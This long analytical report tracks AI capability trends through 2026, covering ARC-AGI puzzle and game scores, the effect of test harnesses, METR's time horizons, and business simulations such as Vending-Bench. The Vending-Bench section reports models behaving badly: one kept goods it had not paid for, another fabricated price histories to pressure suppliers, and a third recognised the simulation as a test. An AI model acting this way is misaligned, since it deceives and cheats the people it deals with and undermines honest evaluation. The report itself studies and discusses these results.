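Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came mainly from support for images and audio, a much larger context window, and better mathematics. The image, audio and context gains fit Aschenbrenner's claim that models were weak mainly because they lacked equipment. But Khoja and Hiscott also suggest that audio may lag because big AI companies give it low priority. They cite Sesame AI, a start-up whose voice models were well ahead of those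 from the leading companies. This fits the view that skills improve where somebody works on them.

Some of the profile is specific to OpenAI's models. GPT-5 scored only 4 for retrieval partly because it gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on a test of obscure facts. Anthropic's Claude models gave false answers much less often.

The total of 57 also lets strong domains make up for weak ones. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) questions using a simple average for this reason. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give both models zero because each has a zero among its scores. A zero is too harsh for work a model can finish in one sitting, where it may not need to store anything for later. It is about right for a job that depends on learning over months, such as the drop-in remote worker's. Hendrycks and colleagues say that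 their score does not directly predict automation.

No comparable scores exist for the models of 2026. In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' project still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still relied on the 2025 table. One reason may be that the definition is a list of tasks for people to assess by hand, not an automated test. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 with a good harness would score higher, especially on memory, but doubted it would reach 100% in every domain.

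The closest thing to a newer profile is the Policy Lab's four-axis index, which compares models from up to August 2026 with nine human tiers. In its main result, the best models were above every tier in scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. They were just reaching the skilled generalist tier on long computer-based tasks. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but were still behind experts. The profile is jagged, but its weak parts are closer to human level than GPT-5's zero for memory storage might suggest.

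These results cover different domains, so they can't extend the line from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and the scientific tests mostly reward broad recall. Four of the ten runs of the statistical model also placed the human tiers differently, with the best models still below the average person on the puzzles. Both placements fit the scores equally well, and *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* identifies better human baselines as the best way to narrow the uncertainty.

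## Trends in solving unfamiliar problems

The Policy Lab's index did not make clear whether the best models had passed the average person on abstract puzzles. Tests of such puzzles go back to 2019, when the AI researcher François Chollet released ARC-AGI-1, the first in what is now a series of three. In the accompanying paper, he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. By that definition, a program that plays Go superbly after millions of practice games has not shown much intelligence. Chollet wanted tasks on which neither knowledge nor practice would help, which meant tasks that were easy for people but hard for the AI of the time.

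### Two tests with coloured grids

In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on average. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded, describes how AI systems have done on these tasks. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of them by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models grew enormously over the next few years but improved little on these tasks, and in March 2026 the newest ones still did poorly if they had to answer without reasoning first.

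This is unusually direct evidence about scale in the narrow sense, and it counts against the idea that a larger pretraining run improves a model at everything, at least when the model cannot think before it answers. Progress came with OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* warned that people would have to revise all their intuitions about AI capabilities.

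ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but tasks that combine several rules and take people about five minutes. Members of the public averaged 60%, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, though another post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, notes that it is unclear which tasks that average covers. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and Claude Fable 5 had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 the month before. ARC-AGI-2 was close to saturation 16 months after its release, whereas ARC-AGI-1 had stayed hard for about five years.

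### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a 64×64 grid and makes one move at a time by pressing a key, clicking on a cell or undoing the last move. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The games have no instructions or stated goal, and they contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. Each has at least six levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

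The designers checked that each game was new by looking at whether one program could solve two games while being no more than half as long as two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

In the game cd82, the player copies a pattern in the corner of the screen by turning a bucket and dipping it in paint. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the bucket by its fourth move and the key that dipped it by its sixth. It never worked out that the goal was to copy the pattern, and it scored zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found many similar failures, where a model identified what a key did but not what it was for. GPT-5.5 mistook one game for Breakout. In another, Opus 4.7 won the first level with a false theory of what clicking did, then kept that theory and lost the second. On ARC-AGI-3 as a whole, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and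 Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

Scores depend on the number of moves as well as on winning. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of moves the model took, then:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Under ARC Prize's scoring guide, a model's score falls steeply as it takes more moves than the baseline. With a baseline of 10 moves, for example, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and a model that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5, so a model that finishes only the first four can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%.

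ARC Prize paid 458 members of the public to play the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. They saw each game only once. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. According to the figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games, and only two of the fourteen people who tried one of those games solved it. In *momom2's Shortform*, forum user momom2 called the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed.

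That criticism is fair about the 100% mark, which represents a typical successful player at every level. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48%, so that is the better mark for comparing a model with an average adult. But the first models to take the test scored about half a percent, far below both marks.

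### From half a percent to 100%

That gap closed within eight months. Unless noted, the table gives scores on games that ARC Prize has not published. The last two columns separate the standard harness, which keeps only the model's own notes, from harnesses that preserve the model's reasoning between moves. The standard-harness scores for October and November come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

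| Release in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

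With reasoning preserved, models saturated ARC-AGI-3 in just over five months, about a third of the time they took to saturate ARC-AGI-2. With the standard harness, they still haven't saturated ARC-AGI-3. In both setups, a model first passed OpenAI's estimate of the average tester's score in September, but that estimate is for the public games, which may be easier. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones.

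ARC Prize had expected models to need far more moves than people even in the games they solved, but it reported in September that this no longer held. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Trial-and-error methods still waste moves, but once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. A small improvement in understanding can therefore raise a game's score from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, so the steep rise in the table probably exaggerates how quickly the underlying skill improved.

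Matching people was also expensive. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, which would be about $139 a game even if it had covered all 135 games. ARC Prize's human players cost roughly $13 per attempt, before bonuses.

### How much was the harness

News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the two scores came from different harnesses. ARC Prize had run Astra with both harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort.

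| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Constantin stresses the bottom row. With its context preserved, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest effort setting, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the standard harness. Effort hardly matters when context is preserved, but it matters a great deal with the standard harness, presumably because a model that keeps losing its earlier reasoning has to work out much of the game again at each move. That would also explain why the standard-harness runs cost $26,000 to $50,000 each, compared with $17,000 to $24,000 when the harness preserved the reasoning.

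OpenAI had described this problem in July, when it looked into Sol's low score. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not to the plans behind them. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text.

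Chollet largely accepted the point, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He said that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he finds this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs.

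His distinction is sensible. People in ARC Prize's study kept their memories between moves, so preserving a model's reasoning makes the comparison fairer. Companies using a model as a worker would also preserve its reasoning. A harness designed around these games is different because its designers supply some of the intelligence. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached about 99% this way, while Opus 4.8's official score was about 1.5%. But the games were public, and the team reran the lowest-scoring ones with a stronger model and kept the better score.

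Constantin's headline goes too far, though. With reasoning preserved for both models, Astra scored 99.9% and Sol 38.3%, even though Sol had the advantage of playing the public games. OpenAI's models also improved when the harness stayed the same, from 0.4% to 7.8% to 62.7% to 70.3%. This is the cleanest series available, because The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize's software gave Claude models features that OpenAI's lacked. The harness explains why Astra scored 99.9% rather than 62.7%, but not why it beat Sol.

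### Cheap and expensive models from one developer

Comparing models that one developer releases within a few weeks of each other shows the effect of size better than a trend over time does, because those models probably share much of their training. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models, but Haiku is the cheapest of the three Claude models below and Fable is the most expensive. The last row shows a model from Thinking Machines, another company.

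| Model | Release in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Fable's lead over Haiku is 9.5 points on ARC-AGI-1, 32.5 on ARC-AGI-2 and almost 95 on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic released Haiku after Sonnet, so age doesn't explain Haiku's low score. If price is a reasonable guide to size, larger models are much better at the newest kind of puzzle. The gaps on the older tests are smaller partly because scores near 100% can't rise much further.

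Price is only a proxy. Anthropic may also have given Haiku less reinforcement learning, or less practice at games. ARC Prize's list doesn't show which harness produced the ARC-AGI-3 scores for Haiku and Sonnet. Fable's 97.7% can't have come from the standard harness, on which it scored 81.2%, but even that lower score is 78 points above Haiku's.

Inkling 2 Small's results are hard to explain by a single general ability. It nearly matches Sonnet on both grid tests but is 70 points behind on the games. A different harness could account for some of the gap, but preserving GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning only tripled its score, and tripling Inkling's would bring it to about 8%. Sol showed a similar pattern in July, when it scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Evidently, a model can be good at working out a rule from examples without being good at finding one by experiment.

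A system also doesn't need to be huge to score well if its designers build it for the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in ARC Prize's competition that used an open model of 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on one graphics card without internet access. The entry scored 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard, slightly above Sonnet 5.5's official result, although the two didn't necessarily play the same games. Its agents tested guesses about each game in short bursts of moves and kept files of the rules they had confirmed and the guesses they had rejected. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, and he credits the result to many complementary choices in design and training. Faisal also reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on ARC-AGI-2, though nobody would expect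 a model that small to do office work.

### A general skill or a familiar kind of puzzle

In spring 2026, when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores then rose about as fast as they could. In September, ARC Prize called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but declined to call it AGI, having said at the test's launch that saturating it would not prove AGI.

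The alternative explanation is that developers trained their models for a published target. A reader argued this in July, in a comment on Alberto's article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The reader thought that developers always beat such tests the same way, by building large collections of similar games, and that accumulating experience defeats the purpose of a test of novelty.

ARC Prize believes that models have been trained on puzzles like those in its first two tests, whether or not developers intended it. A program can check the answers to these grid puzzles, so a developer can have a model invent millions of new ones and practise on them. The test files store colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. One clue was that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colour names in its reasoning, although ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither the test nor this code. Practice on this scale could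 also work for ARC-AGI-3, because its games show whether the player has won.

OpenAI noted that the two harness settings it changed for Astra do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. This is true, but it does not address which games the model was trained on.

The best evidence comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, which developers could not have trained on directly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, and that it improved on Opus 4.8 by much less there than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, which was possible because Anthropic developed Opus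 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format was public.

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. He is right that one game proves little, but the overall scores on Witness are harder to dismiss, because Opus 5 was statistically tied with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had scored 30 points less on ARC-AGI-2. Ning later said that Opus 5 did show broader gains on Witness, but much smaller ones. He expects progress on interactive puzzles to resemble progress in coding, where models first mastered a few well-known tests and then a widening range of real work.

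Results on other tests with new material are more favourable. OpenAI points out that Sol beat Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended, though the game is a sequel to a very well-known one. OpenAI also built a hacking test for Astra from software flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39% and Sol 5.5%, so the improvement carried over to flaws that neither model could have read about. Both scored far higher on the original version of the test (100% and 78.5%), perhaps because the recent flaws are harder or because the models remembered some of the older ones. Even the recent flaws involved a familiar kind of work, because AI companies train their models heavily on code.

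The same goes for the major mathematical results of 2026. According to Faisal, ARC Prize's team thinks the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, drew on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3: finding goals, planning, memory and exploration. No model could have memorised that proof, so producing it took more than recall. But models have also had more practice with automatic checks in mathematics than in any other field.

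These results look like a real improvement over a limited range of problems. Developers may well have used similar games for practice, but Astra still had to work out the rules of games it had never seen, and it did so in fewer moves than most of the players who succeeded. The results don't show that models can now handle any unfamiliar problem. ARC Prize says that its games are "deterministic" and "closed-ended" and do not represent the complexity of the real world. In these games, the same move in the same position always has the same effect and there is always a way to win, but Toner's colleague has no such guarantees with the university portals.

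Each of the three ARC-AGI tests lasted less time than the one before, falling from about five years to 16 months to five months, as Aschenbrenner's side would predict. But models that had nearly saturated one test started close to zero on the next, which favours the view that models gain skills where developers train them. ARC Prize aims to find what AI still can't do, though, so low starting scores were likely in any case.

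Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones. A low first score would be hard to interpret. But a high score from a model finished before the format became public would be much stronger evidence of a general skill than another 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

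## Trends in long-running work

A player can finish an ARC-AGI-3 game in one sitting, but much paid work takes days or weeks. A model doing such work has to remember what it has tried, notice its own mistakes and keep pursuing the right goal. METR's series of time horizons is the longest record of progress on this kind of work. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so it is a weaker guide to other jobs.

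### How task length becomes a time horizon

METR measures how long a task is by paying professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, reports that a task typically gets about four human attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it has no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

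A model then attempts every task about six times, and a program marks the results. METR fits a curve to the marks:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes. α is higher for more capable models, and β is how steeply success falls each time task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the t at which p is 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the t at which p is 0.8. On METR's original tasks, β averaged roughly 0.6. With that slope, a model whose 50% horizon is two hours would perform as follows.

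| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model completes it |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, and agents that succeed are usually several times faster than people. METR also warns that the people it timed knew nothing about the project beforehand, much like a new hire or a freelancer. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do half of what an experienced employee does in a day. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand copies of the model could solve them at the same time, whereas a long task can't easily be split among copies.

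### From minutes to at least 16 hours

Most of the estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR did not rerun GPT-3.5 (2022) on the new tasks, so the series starts with GPT-4.

| Release | Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
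| April 2025 | o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The horizon grew at least 270-fold in about three years. The estimated pace depends on the starting year. METR's doubling time is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, the horizon would grow about 4-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold in a year, respectively. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The post forecasts slower growth starting in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable fraction of computing spending and developers can no longer expand it so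 quickly.

Even people who follow the trend closely expected less. Ajeya Cotra, whose report Karnofsky drew on for his copy count, now works at METR. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) acknowledged that this already looked much too conservative by early March, because Opus 4.6 had reached about half that figure with ten months to go. She doesn't take the 12 hours literally, though, because of the uncertainty shown by the intervals in the table.

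To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so there is very little data to fit the long end of the curve for Mythos Preview. The lengths of long tasks are also the least reliable, because METR had timed people on just 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer and estimated the rest. Small choices in the analysis also matter more in this range. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a fitting mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by up to a quarter, with less effect on earlier ones.

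The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. Whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers remains untested. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would differ from the estimate.

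Equal steps on the chart may also not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the apparent progress between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models required little improvement in ability.

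METR stopped adding models to this chart in May 2026. In November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from a new set of tasks. The new set includes tasks that would take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. In a separate evaluation that fits this pattern, METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

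### Half the time and four times out of five

Few employers would keep someone who failed half of their assignments, so the 80% horizon is closer to what a business needs. In METR's formula, β alone determines the ratio between the two horizons:

50% horizon / 80% horizon = 2^(1.39 / β)

The ratio is about 5 when β is 0.6 and about 11 when β is 0.4. If newer models were getting better at long tasks without getting more dependable, β would fall and the 80% horizon would drop further behind.

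GPT-5's results in 2025 didn't show the 50% and 80% horizons separating, though some people thought they did. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's original figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A commenter took the 80% figure as strong evidence against AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress whose curve showed an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of that year. GPT-5 did fall far below that curve, but both horizons had risen by about a quarter from the previous records of 1 hour 50 minutes and 20 minutes.

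Claude Opus 4.5 provided stronger evidence that November. Its time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of nearly 11. Sceptics replied that the high ratio was probably due to chance. The 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from under 2 hours to 21 hours, and a model with a true horizon near the bottom of that range would have had an ordinary ratio.

By early 2026, the longest 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, nearly three times GPT-5's. The 50% horizon had risen from GPT-5's 3.6 hours on the revised tasks to about 12 hours, a little over three times as long. The change of tasks may account for some of the rise at 80%, so this comparison can't rule out a modest divergence, but it doesn't suggest a large one. METR considers the two trends very similar.

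Unreliability can also mean either that a model consistently fails at some tasks or that its results vary between attempts at the same task. On tasks about as long as its own horizon, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and was inconsistent only on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 models they studied. In 83% of the cases where a model tried a task repeatedly, all the attempts had the same result, compared with the 60% they would expect if each attempt were independent. Much of the unreliability on METR's tasks therefore comes from models being able to do some tasks and not others. A company that knew in advance which tasks a model could do could rely on it well beyond its 80% horizon, but the consultants in the Boston Consulting Group experiment show how hard this is to know.

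### Research tasks inside AI companies

METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work. They come with complete instructions and a program that scores the answer. When people judged the finished work as a whole, the models' performance dropped substantially.

OpenAI has since measured how its agents do on tasks that its researchers actually gave them. In September 2026 it said it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in data OpenAI released in November, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of the jobs that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference,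 the software that runs finished models. These results are compatible with OpenAI's September claim, because a system that sometimes completes a three-day task with a person directing it can still fail about half the three-hour tasks it does alone.

The science-fiction writer and technologist Ramez Naam thinks these data refute the famous charts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares 80% horizons on real tasks at OpenAI and Google with the horizons predicted from the same models' scores on Epoch's capability index. The predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. His figures imply that the real horizons are only about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than its predicted horizon.

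Naam and METR both rightly warn against reading a benchmark horizon as a forecast of office work. But Naam reconstructed his long horizons, because METR had published no measurement for these models, and the 80% standard is very sensitive to impossible tasks. Benchmark designers remove these tasks, but researchers sometimes give an agent an idea that could never work. Naam lists this objection himself. If one real task in ten is impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. With β at 0.6, this cuts its 80% horizon by more than half and its 50% horizon by less than a quarter. If one task in five were impossible, not even a perfect agent could exceed 80%. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of Naam's gap, though they would have to be quite common to explain a factor of 33.

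The judgment tasks in METR's November update avoid some of this trouble, because people performed or marked the same work. Models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. Because the scale only places models some distance above or below a bar, nobody can calculate a doubling time to compare with the one for coding.

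### Horizons in other domains

The only broad comparison of time horizons across fields is METR's, from July 2025. METR took nine existing benchmarks, estimated how long each question takes a person, and inferred the models' horizons from their published scores.

| Kind of task | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, science questions, mathematics contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
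| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | About the same |
| Driving (Tesla's software) | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

Computer use stayed about two years behind the intellectual tasks. Driving fell further behind. It doubled every 20 months, which is an improvement of about half in a year, while a skill that doubles every four months improves eightfold. The method did not work for videos, because a question about an hour of footage isn't much harder than one about a minute of it. Models already answered well over half of the questions about hour-long videos.

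METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. This lends some support to Aschenbrenner's side, but METR doubts that its benchmarks represent the economy. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly don't test. The estimates for computer use are also shaky, because METR took the task lengths for OSWorld, the main test, from demonstrations and had to assume its β. Since computer use was the only domain with short horizons, METR said it could not tell whether such domains would catch up or stagnate.

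In May 2026, METR's page on time horizons still relied on this comparison for other fields, so the best cross-domain evidence dates from before GPT-5. OSWorld scores have risen a lot since, but higher scores on one test don't show whether the horizon is still 40 to 100 times shorter.

### A simulated year in business

METR's longest tasks take a person about 30 hours. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, tries to measure whether a model can stay on course for far longer. In its Vending-Bench simulation, a model runs a vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock and sets prices over about 2,000 turns or more, and none of these steps is hard on its own.

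In the first version, from February 2025, even good models broke down in some runs. A model would forget an order, or assume a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, and then go off on a tangent from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns didn't coincide with the context window filling up, so a bigger window alone would probably not have prevented them.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives each model $500 and scores it by its bank balance at the end of the year. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported that the model averaged about $5,500, compared with about $570 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had averaged $15,515.

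Newer models don't always earn more. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5 ($11,182) and Opus 4.7 ($10,937). The stated margin on Opus 5's average is about $2,100 either way, so the drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 could be luck. Claude Fable 5.2 did worse still, coming twelfth in November according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), despite leading Epoch's general index.

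Fable 5.2 was still coherent. It recognised the simulation and recalled details from the paper that describes it. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a set-up, and it took customer complaints for test questions. It placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. Other models earned more by behaving badly. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Sol, which came second with $14,428, kept goods it had not paid for, and that Opus 5.5 made up price histories to use against suppliers. A bank balance was a fair measure of coherence when models became incoherent halfway through the year, but among models that get through the year, it also reflects business sense and scruples.

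These results are usually compared with a figure of about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance. That figure is Andon Labs' calculation of what a good strategy could earn, not a person's actual score. The gap shows that models have plenty of room to improve, but not that they are worse than a human shopkeeper, who might also fall well short of $63,000.

Real customers are harder to find. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reported that all fifteen had lost money by the end. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, losing an average of $89, but it made no sales. Most businesses that people start would also be losing money after three days, so this is weak evidence about models' ability to run one. A longer trial with human competitors would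 be much more informative.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, includes the human comparison that the vending machine lacks. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Reviewers compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. At launch, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. The projects had taken freelancers about 29 hours on average, but their length explains only some of the failures. On a software task of that length, METR's curve with β at 0.6 would have given GPT-5 about a 14% chance of success. The remaining gap is probably due to the kind of work, much of which depends on images, video and design files. The 2.5% result is a baseline from before the models of 2026, and it can't show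 how fast agents have improved at this kind of work.

### Whether long tasks have improved faster than short ones

In coding, models' coherence over long tasks has grown at about the same pace as their skill on short ones. If long projects required a separate skill that models were slow to acquire, each generation would improve more on short tasks than on long ones, and the slope β would get steeper. It would get flatter if models were acquiring that skill unusually fast. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's original analysis, which gives every model its own β, with a version in which all models share one. The shared β predicted results on unseen tasks better by 11 of 12 measures. This means that when a newer model's odds of completing a five-minute coding task doubled, its odds on a five-hour one roughly doubled too.

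Small gains in reliability compound over a long task, which may help explain the 270-fold rise in the horizon. METR suggests that a model's chance of completing a long task may be the product of its chances of completing each step. If so, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, and one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time has an even chance of completing 138. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, even though it improves reliability on each step by only half a percentage point. Horizons could therefore have grown this quickly without models acquiring a new ability to carry out long projects.

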